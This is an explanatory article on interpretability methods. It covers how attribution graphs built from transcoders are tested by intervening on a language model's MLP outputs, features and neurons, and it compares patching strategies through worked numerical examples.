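# Testing Attribution Graphs by Intervening on the Original Model

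## What an attribution graph claims about a model

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps by which a language model produced one output. Its nodes are the words of the prompt, internal units that often match a concept a person can name, and candidate next words. Each arrow is labeled with a number for how strongly one node contributed to another. Two companion papers from the AI company Anthropic established the technique in its current form. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) described the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight production model.

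Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". In Lindsey and colleagues' graph for this answer, a path runs from units for Dallas to units for Texas, and then to units that favour the word "Austin". This path suggests that the model worked out the state first and the capital second. It may well have, but the graph is drawn from a more readable stand-in, which gives the same answer but may reach it differently. The researchers therefore treat the graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing the original model's internals. For example, they suppress Texas and check whether "Austin" becomes less likely.

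### How a transformer computes

Claude, like most current language models, is a transformer, a network that takes in text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and outputs one new token at a time. The model first looks up an embedding for each token, which is a vector, or long list of numbers. Every layer then adds to that vector. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) writes a layer as two additions, one from an attention layer and one from an MLP layer. The running total at each token position is the residual stream, so its value at any depth equals the embedding plus everything that earlier components have added. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the stream as a shared communication channel. Researchers say a component "writes" to the stream when it adds a vector and "reads" from it when it takes the stream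 as input.

An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works within a single token position. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the residual stream and passes it through a nonlinear function, and the layer adds their combined output back to the residual stream. Attention layers move information between positions. Each attention head computes an attention pattern, which sets how much each position takes from earlier ones, and applies a linear transformation to the information it moves. Most models also normalize the residual stream before each layer by dividing it by a measure of its size.

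After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely the model is to output it.

### Features in place of neurons

Neurons would be the obvious nodes for a graph, but they are hard to read. A typical neuron is polysemantic: it responds to several unrelated things, probably because models represent more concepts than they have neurons. A transcoder gets around this. It is a second, much wider network that researchers train to predict an MLP layer's output from the same input, with only a few of its units active at a time. Those units are the features. In symbols, a transcoder computes

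z = ReLU(Ex + b), then ŷ = Dz + c

where x is the MLP layer's input, z the list of feature activations and ŷ the predicted output. ReLU is the function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. Each feature has its own row in E, the encoder vector, which determines how strongly the feature responds to a given input. It also has its own column in D, the decoder vector, which is what the feature writes when active. Dunefsky and colleagues trained their transcoders to minimize the squared error of the prediction plus a penalty on total activation, and the penalty keeps most features at zero. To name a feature, a researcher looks at the passages of text that activate it most.

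The transcoder just described is the per-layer kind, with one transcoder for each MLP layer. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which each feature reads at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The CLT predicts a layer's MLP output by summing what the features at that layer and all earlier ones write to it. This makes graphs shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the CLT collapsed into features at the first layer. However, the CLT's causal structure differs from that of the original model, which may really contain that chain of repeated steps.

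### A stand-in for one prompt

A replacement model is a rough copy of the original model in which a transcoder's output replaces the output of every MLP layer. For an 18-layer research model, the largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained had 10 million features, with about 88 active on an average token. The resulting replacement model's top next-token prediction matched the original's on half of the test prompts. To exclude easy cases, the test set included only prompts where the original was correct but less than 80% confident. Small errors in early layers grow as later layers process them.

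For a graph, the researchers want a closer match to the original model than the general replacement model gives, so they build a local replacement model for a single prompt. They first run the original model on that prompt and record its MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalization divisors. Unlike the general replacement model, the local one keeps the attention patterns and divisors fixed at their recorded values, and at every layer and token position it adds back a constant vector equal to the recorded MLP output minus the transcoder's prediction.

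This construction reproduces the original model's logits exactly on the prompt it was built for. Both models have the same embeddings and attention patterns. At the first MLP layer, the prediction plus the recorded error equals the true output, so the next layer receives the same input as in the original. The same reasoning applies to each later layer, up to the logits.

That argument holds however poor the transcoder is. Even with a transcoder that had no features, the replacement would match the original exactly, because the constants would supply every MLP output in full. So exact agreement on the prompt is no evidence that the two models work alike. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and drifts away from it elsewhere. They use the term mechanistic faithfulness for the degree to which the replacement computes its results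 in the same way as the original, and they measure it by perturbing both models and comparing the responses.

With attention patterns and normalization fixed, the only nonlinearity left is the threshold at which each feature switches on. Everything between one feature's output and another feature's input is linear, so a researcher can calculate exactly how much each source contributes to a feature's activation.

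### Nodes and edges

The graph has a node for each token's embedding, each active feature at each position, each error constant and each of the likeliest next tokens. An edge from a source feature to a later target has the weight

edge weight = a × w

where a is the source's activation on this prompt and w is the linear weight from source to target. In the simplest case, two features of per-layer transcoders at the same token position, Dunefsky and colleagues obtain w by multiplying the source's decoder vector with the target's encoder vector. More generally w adds up every linear route between the two, including routes through attention heads.

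Apart from any constant bias, the edges entering a feature add up to its preactivation, the value that must exceed the feature's threshold for it to activate. The blog post *One Nonlinearity Left* checked this in an eight-layer toy CLT, and the largest discrepancy was about 10⁻¹⁵, which is rounding error.

An edge therefore predicts that setting its source to zero, with every other node held fixed, will lower the target's preactivation by exactly the edge weight, and that doubling the source will raise it by the same amount. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) calls this the direct effect, the part that no other node mediates, and notes that the number is exact only given the attention patterns and normalization of the original run. If removing a feature would change where an attention head attends, no edge records that change. *Tracing Attention Computation Through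 Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this can leave out. When a prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the original kind of graph traces the answer "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't explain why the model attended to that word.

The error constants appear as error nodes. They have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, and nobody can interpret them, so any path traced back to an error node stops there. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware written in scrambled letters, which the model refused. They could not trace where the refusal came from because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. In a later review by researchers from five organizations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that error nodes block the important circuits in many cases.

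### A three-feature example

A made-up case small enough to work by hand shows what a graph predicts. Suppose a local replacement model has three active features in successive layers and one logit of interest, with no error nodes:

- A is active at 4.
- B = ReLU(0.5A) = 2.
- C = ReLU(B + 0.25A) = 3.
- The logit is 2C = 6.

Multiplying each source's activation by its linear weight gives four edges:

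```
A (4) --2--> B (2) --2--> C (3) --6--> logit (6)
A (4) ---------1--------> C (3)
```

The edges into C are 2 and 1, and they add up to its activation of 3, as they should.

If we remove B, C falls from 3 to 1 because the edge from B to C has weight 2, and the logit falls from 6 to 2. A does not change because it is upstream of B.

Removing A takes more care because A affects C both directly and through B. If B stays at 2, C loses only A's direct contribution of 1, and the logit ends at 4. But B gets all of its input from A, so B should also drop to zero, which removes the other 2 from C. This is a knock-on effect, one that reaches its target through another feature that the intervention changed. With it included, C and the logit both go to zero.

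| | A | B | C | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| B removed | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| A removed, B held at 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| A removed, B free to respond | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Graph influence

Real graphs have far too many paths to follow by hand. To measure how much one node matters to another over all of them, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges entering each node so that they sum to 1. They arrange the results in a matrix **A** and compute

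**B** = **A** + **A**² + **A**³ + …

The bold letters are matrices and are unrelated to features A and B. The strength of a path is the product of the rescaled edges along it. **A** contains the strengths of one-step paths, **A**² contains the summed strengths of two-step paths, and so on. **B** is the sum of these matrices, so each entry is the total strength of all paths from one node to another, which is called graph influence. The series is finite because edges only run forward through the network.

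In the example, the rescaled edges into C are 2/3 from B and 1/3 from A, and every other node has a single input, which rescales to 1. B's influence on the logit is therefore 2/3. A's influence is 1/3 through its direct edge to C plus 2/3 through B, for a total of 1. These values happen to equal the fractions of the logit lost by removing B (4/6) or A (6/6).

That match depends on the numbers chosen for the example. If the weight from A to C is changed to −0.25, A inhibits C directly, C becomes 2 − 1 = 1, and the logit becomes 2. B's influence is still 2/3 because the calculation ignores signs, but removing B now leaves C with a negative input and reduces the logit to zero. Influence is therefore best read as a ranking. Removing a high-influence node should disturb the output more than removing a low-influence one, but the ranking doesn't give the direction of the change or its size in logits.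 Researchers have measured how well the ranking holds in original models.

It is usually used for pruning. The default settings of Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the logits, which cuts the number of nodes roughly tenfold. Hundreds can still remain, and many are near-duplicates. For example, when the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three separate features respond to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for the acronym, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes. Ameisen and colleagues merge such features into a supernode, which they treat as one unit on that prompt. "Texas" in the Dallas graph is also a supernode.

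They do the grouping by hand because they found no automatic method that met their needs, and they admit that it is somewhat subjective. This gives a researcher some room to choose the grouping that makes the best story. As a partial safeguard, Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groupings before measuring the results of any intervention.

### Why the test has to happen in the original model

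Testing the graph inside the local replacement model would not show whether the original model works as drawn, though it would be convenient because every feature is already a working part there. Removing B there lowers the logit to 2 because the replacement model runs on the same weights that produced the edges. The test could at most reveal a forecasting error, which would be a reason to forecast more carefully. For example, *One Nonlinearity Left* suppressed one early feature in its toy CLT and found that about 20 of the 96 features in each layer crossed their thresholds, which threw off predictions that simply added up edges.

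Suppose that the last MLP layer in the original model, whose output feature C stands in for, depends only on A and adds 1.5 × A to the logit. When A is 4, the layer adds 6, so the transcoder reproduces its output on this prompt without error and the graph looks the same as before. Removing A from the original model reduces the logit to zero, as the graph predicts. Removing B leaves the logit at 6, but the graph predicts 2. Of these two experiments, only removing B exposes the mistake, and it has to be done in the original model.

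Measuring C's activation would not have revealed the problem. A researcher computes it by applying C's encoder vector to the residual stream, so removing B's contribution from the stream lowers it from 3 to 1 whatever the last MLP layer does next. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that when attention patterns are fixed, interventions are almost guaranteed to confirm direct effects between features, even in the original model. The real test is the indirect effects further downstream. Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to the change in the model's output.

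## How a feature is changed inside the original model

Features belong to the transcoder, so researchers cannot switch off a Texas feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. They can instead change the vector that an MLP layer adds to the residual stream. To suppress the Texas feature, they subtract its contribution, as computed with the transcoder, from that vector.

### From an activation to a vector

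With a per-layer transcoder, the procedure takes two runs of the original model on the same prompt:

1. Run the prompt normally and record what goes into the chosen MLP layer at the chosen token.
2. Apply the transcoder's encoder to that input, which gives the list of feature activations z.
3. Copy the list and overwrite the entry for one feature with a new value. Call the new list z′.
4. Multiply the difference z′ − z by the decoder matrix D.
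5. Run the prompt again and, at the same layer and token, add the resulting vector to the MLP's output before it enters the residual stream.

If y is the MLP's own output, the altered output is

y′ = y + D(z′ − z)

Hanna and Ameisen intervened in this way on Qwen-3, a family of open models from Alibaba, and *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) gives the same formula. When only one feature changes, every other entry of z′ − z is zero and the added vector is simply

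(a′ − a) × d

where a is the feature's old activation, a′ the new one and d its decoder vector. The encoder serves only as a gauge. Because the addition comes after the MLP, it leaves the other features at that layer and token as they were, since those depend on the MLP's input. The first components to respond are in the next layer.

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source library in which four numbers specify an intervention. For example, (8, 3, 3829, 5.0) sets feature 3829 of layer 8 to 5.0 at token position 3. The library then returns the new logits and every feature's new activation.

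The token position at which a feature is changed matters because the change reaches later tokens only if attention heads carry it there. Changing a feature at one position may be enough to alter a single fact. To change a model's output language, Hanna and colleagues multiplied a group of Spanish features by −2 at every position except the start marker, including the position of each new token the model generated.

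### What happens to the reconstruction error

A transcoder never predicts an MLP's output perfectly, so an intervention has to do something with the part it missed. Suppose the residual stream has only three dimensions and two features are active at the chosen token:

- The Texas feature has activation 3 and decoder vector (1, 0, 2), so it contributes (3, 0, 6).
- A second feature has activation 1 and decoder vector (0, 2, −1), so it contributes (0, 2, −1).

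The transcoder therefore predicts (3, 2, 5) if we take its constant c to be zero. The MLP's true output is (4, 2, 4), so the error is (1, 0, −1).

To set the Texas feature to zero, a researcher adds (0 − 3) × (1, 0, 2) = (−3, 0, −6) to the true output and gets (1, 2, −2). This is the second feature's contribution plus the original error, (0, 2, −1) + (1, 0, −1). Changing a feature this way always leaves the error unchanged. If e is the error, the true output is y = Dz + c + e. Replacing z with z′ gives Dz′ + c + e, which equals y + D(z′ − z). The researcher doesn't need to calculate the constant c or the error e, because both cancel when the old output is subtracted from the new one.

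The alternative is to replace the MLP's output with the transcoder's reconstruction, Dz′ + c. In the example this gives (0, 2, −1), which differs from the right answer by the transcoder's error. Worse, the replacement changes the model even when the researcher changes nothing. With the Texas feature still at 3, the MLP's output goes from (4, 2, 4) to (3, 2, 5). Any shift in the model's answer could then come from removing Texas or from the transcoder's error. Adding only the difference avoids this, because a difference of zero leaves the model unchanged.

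Full replacement is useful for some purposes. Dunefsky and colleagues measured the quality of a transcoder by putting it in place of the MLP and recording how much worse the model became at predicting text. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) replaced a model's MLPs with per-layer transcoders, drew a graph for each step of its written reasoning, and trained a classifier to predict from the shape of the graph whether the step was correct. Such a classifier can work even when the replacement distorts the model somewhat, as long as the graphs carry a usable signal. The same distortion is a bigger problem when testing whether the original model works as the graph shows.

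Keeping the error can make an ablation's effect too small, even when the graph is right about what the feature does. Suppose that later layers in the example detect Texas from the first number of the vector. Ablating the feature lowers that number from 4 to 1 rather than to 0, because the transcoder accounted for only three of the four units. The remaining unit is in the error and still promotes "Austin".

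After the last altered layer, the intervention no longer uses the recorded errors. The original MLPs compute new outputs from the changed residual stream, whereas the local replacement model would keep adding the recorded errors as constants.

### Choosing the new value

Researchers usually give the new value as a steering factor M, the number by which they multiply the old activation. The vector to add is then (M − 1) × a × d. A feature that was silent on the prompt needs an absolute value instead, since any multiple of zero is zero. For the Texas feature above, and for a silent feature with decoder vector (0, 1, 1), the options look like this:

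| Intervention | New activation | Vector added | New MLP output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (factor 1) | 3 | (0, 0, 0) | (4, 2, 4) |
| Ablation (factor 0) | 0 | (−3, 0, −6) | (1, 2, −2) |
| Inversion (factor −1) | −3 | (−6, 0, −12) | (−2, 2, −8) |
| Amplification (factor 2) | 6 | (3, 0, 6) | (7, 2, 10) |
| Silent feature set to 2 | 2 | (0, 2, 2) | (4, 4, 6) |

Ablating a transcoder feature has a natural meaning because the feature is normally zero. Inverting it gives it a negative activation, which the transcoder's ReLU would never produce. In the original model, this amounts to subtracting the feature's contribution twice. Ameisen and colleagues still used a factor of −1 for their acronym and addition prompts, because they often found that setting a feature to zero was too weak to change the output much.

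Amplifying a feature is most useful when a model gets something wrong. Hanna and Ameisen studied sentences in which a model must choose "a" or "an" before a word it has not yet produced, such as "accountant". When the model chose correctly, they set the features for the coming word to zero. When it chose wrongly, they multiplied those features by five.

A researcher can use the formula to activate any silent feature, and each of the Qwen-3 transcoders has 163,840 features, nearly all of them silent on a given token. Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, describes how users of the website Neuronpedia activate one without writing code. They search for a feature that is missing from the graph, such as one for California on the Dallas prompt, and choose a token position and a strength. The graph doesn't show what strength to use, but a researcher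 can base the strength on the feature's value on another prompt where it is active. Hanna and colleagues took their California features from a graph for a prompt about Oakland and set them to ten times their original value, presumably their value on that prompt.

A supernode has no decoder vector of its own, so researchers change it through its members. They multiply every member's activation by the same factor and add each resulting vector at that member's own layer and token. Members can be many layers apart. In the graph that Hanna and colleagues published for the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2 (2B), a small open model from Google, the Texas supernode has six features on the word "Dallas", in layers ranging from 4 to 20. To measure how one supernode responds to a change in another, Ameisen and colleagues add up the activations of the responding supernode's members and divide by their total before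 the change.

Applying the same factor to every supernode doesn't produce equally large interventions, because some supernodes contain more features than others. In the acronym graph, the supernode for saying a word that starts with D has six features, while the supernode for an A in second place has only one. This is partly why inverting that single feature barely affected the answer.

### Why cross-layer features are easy to count twice

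An edge leaving a CLT feature adds up the effects of everything the feature writes, so changing what it writes at a single layer would test only part of the edge. But Ameisen and colleagues warn against adding the feature's decoder vector for each layer as the computation reaches that layer, because this can count the feature's effect more than once.

A small example shows how. Follow one number, the amount of Texas in the residual stream, through three MLP layers of an original model:

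- MLP 1 adds 2.
- MLP 2 adds as much as is already there, which is 2.
- MLP 3 adds half of what is already there, which is half of 4, or 2.

The stream ends up with 6. A CLT trained on this model could represent everything with one feature that reads at layer 1 and writes 2 to each of the three outputs. The CLT's predictions would be perfect, even though the first output causes the second and third in the original model.

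Now ablate that feature by subtracting 2 at every layer during the run:

1. MLP 1 outputs 2, and the subtraction leaves 0.
2. MLP 2 has nothing to copy, so it outputs 0 by itself. The subtraction makes this −2.
3. MLP 3 outputs half of −2, which is −1. The subtraction makes this −3.

| | MLP 1 | MLP 2 | MLP 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered run | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Subtract 2 at each layer during the run | 0 | −2 | −3 | −5 |
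| Overwrite each output with its recorded value minus 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The total comes out at −5 instead of 0 because the first subtraction had already removed MLP 2's contribution, the second removed it again, and MLP 3 passed on half of the surplus. Amplification goes wrong in the same way. Adding 2 at each layer to double the feature gives a total of 17 instead of 12. The excess can grow with the number of layers a feature writes to.

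The last row of the table shows how Ameisen and colleagues avoid this. They calculate the altered MLP outputs in advance from the recorded ones, then overwrite the MLP outputs with those values instead of adding to what the layers produce. The drawback of this method, called constrained patching, is that the layers in the chosen range can't respond to the intervention.

Subtracting at layer 1 alone also gives 0 in this example. But if the three MLPs had each computed Texas independently from the word "Dallas", the CLT could look just the same, and subtracting at layer 1 alone would leave 4 units in place. Subtracting at every layer during the run would then give the correct 0. Which kind of subtraction works therefore depends on how the MLPs in the original model interact, which the researcher doesn't know yet. Overwriting gives 0 in both cases.

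Changing per-layer features one at a time avoids double-counting, but changing a group of them together may not. For example, subtracting all the recorded contributions along the seven-step Copenhagen path in a single run would overshoot, just as changing the CLT feature did. With per-layer features, a researcher can also fix this by reading each activation again during the altered run and removing only what is left of it. That doesn't work for a CLT feature, which is read once, at its first layer, but has many outputs.

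### Is a decoder vector a real part of the model?

A decoder vector doesn't have to match anything in the original model's weights, and more than one set of decoder vectors can meet the training objective about equally well. *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, confirmed that CLTs find interesting structure in a model, but also reported hints that different sparse models may break up the same mechanism in different ways. The gap between decoder vectors and the original model is wider for a CLT, because its causal structure already differs from the model's.

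The model's own neurons could in principle produce the same change as adding a decoder vector. An MLP's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, one for each neuron, and there are usually several times as many neurons as dimensions in the residual stream. Some combination of changes to the neurons would therefore produce practically any decoder vector, and later layers would respond exactly as if the vector had been added directly. This doesn't show that any ordinary text produces that combination.

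A successful intervention therefore shows that later layers are sensitive to a direction, but not that the model has a unit that writes it. As a control, Hanna and Ameisen repeated their interventions with randomly chosen features that were active on the same token. Setting these to zero occasionally did harm, but multiplying them never produced the improvement that multiplying the features for the coming word did. This is good evidence that they had picked the right features, but it can't show that transcoder features are better units than some other set of directions, because the random features came from the same transcoder.

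### Intervening on neurons instead

Neurons don't raise this problem, because they are in the model already. As Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe it, a neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. That vector is a column of the MLP's last weight matrix. If n is the list of neuron activations and W that matrix, changing n to n′ gives

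y′ = y + W(n′ − n)

This is the transcoder formula with the model's own matrix in place of D. The neurons account for all of the MLP's output, so there is no reconstruction error and no need for error nodes.

Ameisen and colleagues note that neurons can be the nodes of an attribution graph without changing the other steps of the method. *ADAG* (2026) does this, keeping the neurons whose contribution to the most likely outputs exceeds a threshold. It then groups them into supernodes and describes them automatically.

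The main objection to switching off a neuron has been that neurons are polysemantic, so switching one off might remove several unrelated things at once. Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by switching neurons off and by moving their outputs to other layers. They looked at what a neuron contributes on a given occasion as well as at the texts that activate it. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" in texts that have little in common, some about the password cracker John the Ripper and others about the Gospel writer John. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

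Each attribution graph covers a single prompt. If a neuron has only one function on that prompt, switching it off there tests that function fairly cleanly, even if the neuron has other functions elsewhere. Switching it off throughout a long and varied text would be a much less clean test, because it could disrupt those other functions too.

Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, and that changing neurons steers a model about as well as trained methods do. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, goes further and argues that researchers mostly don't need a second model trained to approximate the original.

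Neurons are more awkward to intervene on than transcoder features. They are rarely at zero, so setting one to zero doesn't return it to a resting state. In many current models they can also be negative, and the two signs may have different functions. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports Cammarata's estimate that about 90% of neurons have one main function when each sign is counted separately. Inverting a neuron may therefore start a second function as well as stop the first, whereas a transcoder feature has no second function to start when it is made negative.

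A model also needs many neurons for each token. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ablated the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, which raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. The model uses only some of its neurons on any one token, but according to inneratom-ai, the ablation still left 320 active per layer on each token. The CLT for the much smaller 18-layer model used about 88 features per token across all layers. In 23 open models, inneratom-ai found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons, but a larger number, to stay within the same rise in loss. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many per token as the smallest.

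Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact. Removing the concept of Texas this way would therefore require choosing a group of neurons, which leaves as much room for judgment as building a supernode. The arrows between groups would still need testing. *ADAG* scores its neurons by backpropagation from the logits, which estimates the effect of small changes, but switching a neuron off is often a large change.

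## Which later effects are allowed to happen

Removing a feature changes the input to every later layer, and the original model's later layers would normally respond. Researchers may instead hold some layers at recorded values, or use the transcoder to compute how a layer would respond. The same ablation can give quite different results depending on the choice, so a researcher has to know which result the graph predicts.

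The three-feature example shows how far apart the results can be. A is active at 4, B at 2 and C at 3, and the logit is 6. Suppose now that the features belong to a CLT for a model with three MLP layers:

- A reads at layer 1 and writes to the outputs of MLP 1 and MLP 2.
- B reads at layer 2 and writes to the output of MLP 2.
- C reads at layer 3 and writes to the output of MLP 3, which sets the logit.

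B's activation depends only on what A writes at layer 1. C receives 2 from B and 1 from A, with 0.5 coming from each of A's two writes. MLP 1's output therefore contributes 0.5 to C's input, and MLP 2's output contributes the other 2.5.

Suppose for now that the original model works just as the graph shows. Then MLP 2 responds to MLP 1's output by writing B's contribution and A's second contribution, and MLP 3 responds to the total.

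### Constrained patching

Constrained patching fixes the MLP outputs in a range of layers in advance and lets the original model's MLPs in later layers respond to the change. If the range is layers 1 and 2 and the researcher ablates A, MLP 1's output supplies nothing to C. MLP 2's output loses A's 0.5 but keeps B's 2, because the researcher changed only A's part of the recorded output. MLP 3 responds, so C becomes 2 and the logit falls to 4. If the researcher inverts A instead, A's share of C goes from 1 to −1, so C becomes 2 − 1 = 1 and the logit falls to 2.

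B's measured activation can be misleading here. With A removed, applying B's encoder to the residual stream at layer 2 gives 0, so a chart of the experiment would show B as fully suppressed. But MLP 2's output still contains all of B's contribution, so B raises the logit as much as before.

Ameisen and colleagues describe the same awkwardness when they change a layer 1 feature over layers 1 to 5. The change affects feature activations in layer 3, but the fixed MLP outputs at layers 4 and 5 overwrite at least some of the knock-on effects. Some may survive because the MLPs after layer 5 can still respond.

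Fixing the MLP outputs also makes it hard to measure a feature's whole effect. In the example, ablating A removes only a third of the logit, even though the logit depends entirely on A. To bring the logit to zero over this range, a researcher would have to set A to −8, a steering factor of −2. This is one reason experiments with constrained patching often need inversion or something stronger.

### Free propagation

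With free propagation, the researcher changes the feature's contribution and lets the original model compute everything that follows, including new attention patterns. In the example, the researcher removes A's contribution from MLP 1's output and leaves the other layers alone. MLP 2 no longer receives that contribution, so its output contains neither B's contribution nor A's second one. C and the logit go to zero.

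Inverting A also gives a logit of 0. B's input becomes −2, so B stays at zero, and C's input is negative too. Free propagation therefore can't distinguish ablation from inversion here, while constrained patching gives 4 for ablation and 2 for inversion.

This result tests the graph's prediction for all paths together, both A's direct edge to C and the path through B. Agreement shows that the total is right, but not that the graph has divided it correctly between the two paths.

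Free propagation suits per-layer transcoders, whose features each write to a single layer. With a CLT, the double-counting problem returns because the researcher has to decide how to handle a feature's writes to later layers. Leaving A's second write alone worked in the example because MLP 2 produces it in response to MLP 1. If MLP 2 produced it independently, 0.5 of C's input would remain after the ablation and the logit would be 1.

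### Iterative patching

Iterative patching also uses a range of layers, but features inside it can take new values. The transcoder computes those values, and the original model takes over only at the end of the range. Over layers 1 and 2 of the example, the steps are:

1. Set A to its new value and work out the residual stream that layer 2 would receive.
2. Apply the transcoder's encoder to that stream to get a new value for B.
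3. Use the decoder vectors to turn the new values of A and B into the stream that layer 3 would receive.
4. Put that stream into the original model and let MLP 3 respond.

With A at 0, the transcoder sets B to 0, MLP 3 receives nothing that would activate C, and the logit is 0. Inverting A also gives a logit of 0, because the inputs to B and C are both negative.

These numbers match those from free propagation, where the original MLP 2 stops writing B's contribution. In iterative patching, however, the transcoder calculates that this contribution would stop. The experiment therefore relies on the graph being right about how A affects B, and only what happens after layer 2 can count as evidence about the original model.

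The transcoder's inaccuracies also build up, because each layer in the range requires another round of encoding and decoding that starts from the result of the last. For example, if the transcoder understated a change by 20% at every layer, about a third of the change would be left after five layers (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Features that were inactive on the original prompt may also become active. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for testing graphs because it changes the model more precisely and makes individual edges simpler to check.

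### Direct-effect interventions

In a direct-effect intervention, the researcher changes one feature and holds all the others at their original values. The exact figures in the graph apply only if attention patterns and normalization also stay fixed. The change can then reach its target only through the residual stream and the linear part of attention heads.

Ablating A this way leaves the logit at 6. A has no direct edge to the logit, and the researcher is holding C at 3, so the ablation can't affect the logit through C. The researcher can still measure A's effect on C by applying C's encoder to the altered stream. This gives 2 instead of 3, and the difference of 1 is the weight of the edge from A to C.

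This kind of intervention is most useful for comparison. If a feature has a large effect under free propagation but a small one when the other features are held fixed, most of its effect must pass through those features or through attention. Hanna and Ameisen made a similar comparison in Qwen-3 and found that features for an upcoming word had much weaker direct effects than full effects.

### Which mistakes each method can catch

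The four methods differ in what they hold fixed and in which model works out the consequences:

| Method | What the researcher fixes | What the original model recomputes | What the transcoder recomputes | What the result tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained patching | All MLP outputs in the range | MLP outputs after the range | Nothing | Effects that arise after the range |
| Iterative patching | The changed feature | MLP outputs after the range | The other features in the range | Effects after the range, assuming the transcoder is right within it |
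| Direct-effect intervention | Every other feature, attention patterns and normalization | Only the linear steps to the target | Nothing | Direct edges |
| Free propagation | The changed contribution | Everything later, attention included | Nothing | The total over all paths |

The intervention function in Hanna and colleagues' *circuit-tracer* offers three of these: iterative patching (the default), constrained patching, and direct-effects patching.

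The choice matters most when the graph is wrong. Consider two original models that both produce a logit of 6 on the prompt and have the same graph as before, but don't work as it shows:

- **B doesn't need A.** MLP 2 writes B's contribution in response to the word itself and would do so without A. The transcoder has confused the two because they always occurred together in its training text.
- **The logit doesn't need B.** As in the earlier case of a wrong graph, MLP 3 ignores B and adds 1.5 × A to the logit.

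Ablating A in each of them gives these logits:

| Method | Graph's prediction | If B doesn't need A | If the logit doesn't need B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained patching, layers 1–2 | 4 | 4 | **0** |
| Iterative patching, layers 1–2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Direct-effect intervention | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Free propagation | 0 | **4** | 0 |

The results in bold contradict the graph. Constrained patching removes A but leaves B's contribution in place. If B mattered as the graph shows, it would keep the logit at 4, so this test can identify the model that ignores B. Free propagation can't identify that model because removing A also removes B.

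Free propagation reveals the model in which B doesn't need A, because MLP 2 can respond to the intervention and still writes B's contribution. Constrained patching over layers 1 and 2 preserves that contribution whether or not B depends on A, so it gives 4 in both cases.

Iterative patching misses both mistakes in this example. It removes B based on the transcoder's prediction, so MLP 3 receives neither A nor B. It could still expose a mistake about a later layer. But a researcher who used only iterative patching, with a range that covered the features of interest, would have little evidence about how those features affect one another in the original model.

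No single ablation of A catches both mistakes. Ablating A twice, once with free propagation and once with constrained patching over layers 1 and 2, would catch both. Ablating A with free propagation and then ablating B would also work.

### Why direct edges almost always pass

The direct-effect row is the same for all three models, including the two for which the graph is wrong. Measuring feature C instead of the logit wouldn't distinguish them either, because C's measured activation falls from 3 to 2 in all three, as the edge from A predicts.

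The reason is that the measurement repeats the calculation that produced the edge. If e is C's encoder vector and r is the residual stream that C reads, C's preactivation, leaving out any constant bias, is

h = e · r

Ablating A takes a known vector out of r, namely A's activation a times its decoder vectors, with any transfer between tokens set by the recorded attention patterns. If nothing else in r changes, the new preactivation is

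h′ = h − a × w

where w is the linear weight from A to C. The product a × w is the edge weight. Every quantity in it comes from the transcoder, the recorded attention patterns or fixed linear parts of the original model. The MLPs whose behaviour the graph is supposed to explain play no part in it.

A badly trained transcoder would pass the same test. Even if the encoder and decoder were filled with random numbers, the calculated edges would still correctly predict the change in each preactivation. The test is useful for catching programming mistakes, since a failure would mean that the code for the graph and the code for the intervention disagree, but it can't show whether the model uses the features.

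Ameisen and colleagues say that steering experiments are "nearly forced" to confirm direct edges between features when attention is frozen. They say confirmation is guaranteed if the patched range runs up to the layer where the target feature reads its input, because no MLP between the source and the target can then change its output in response to the steering.

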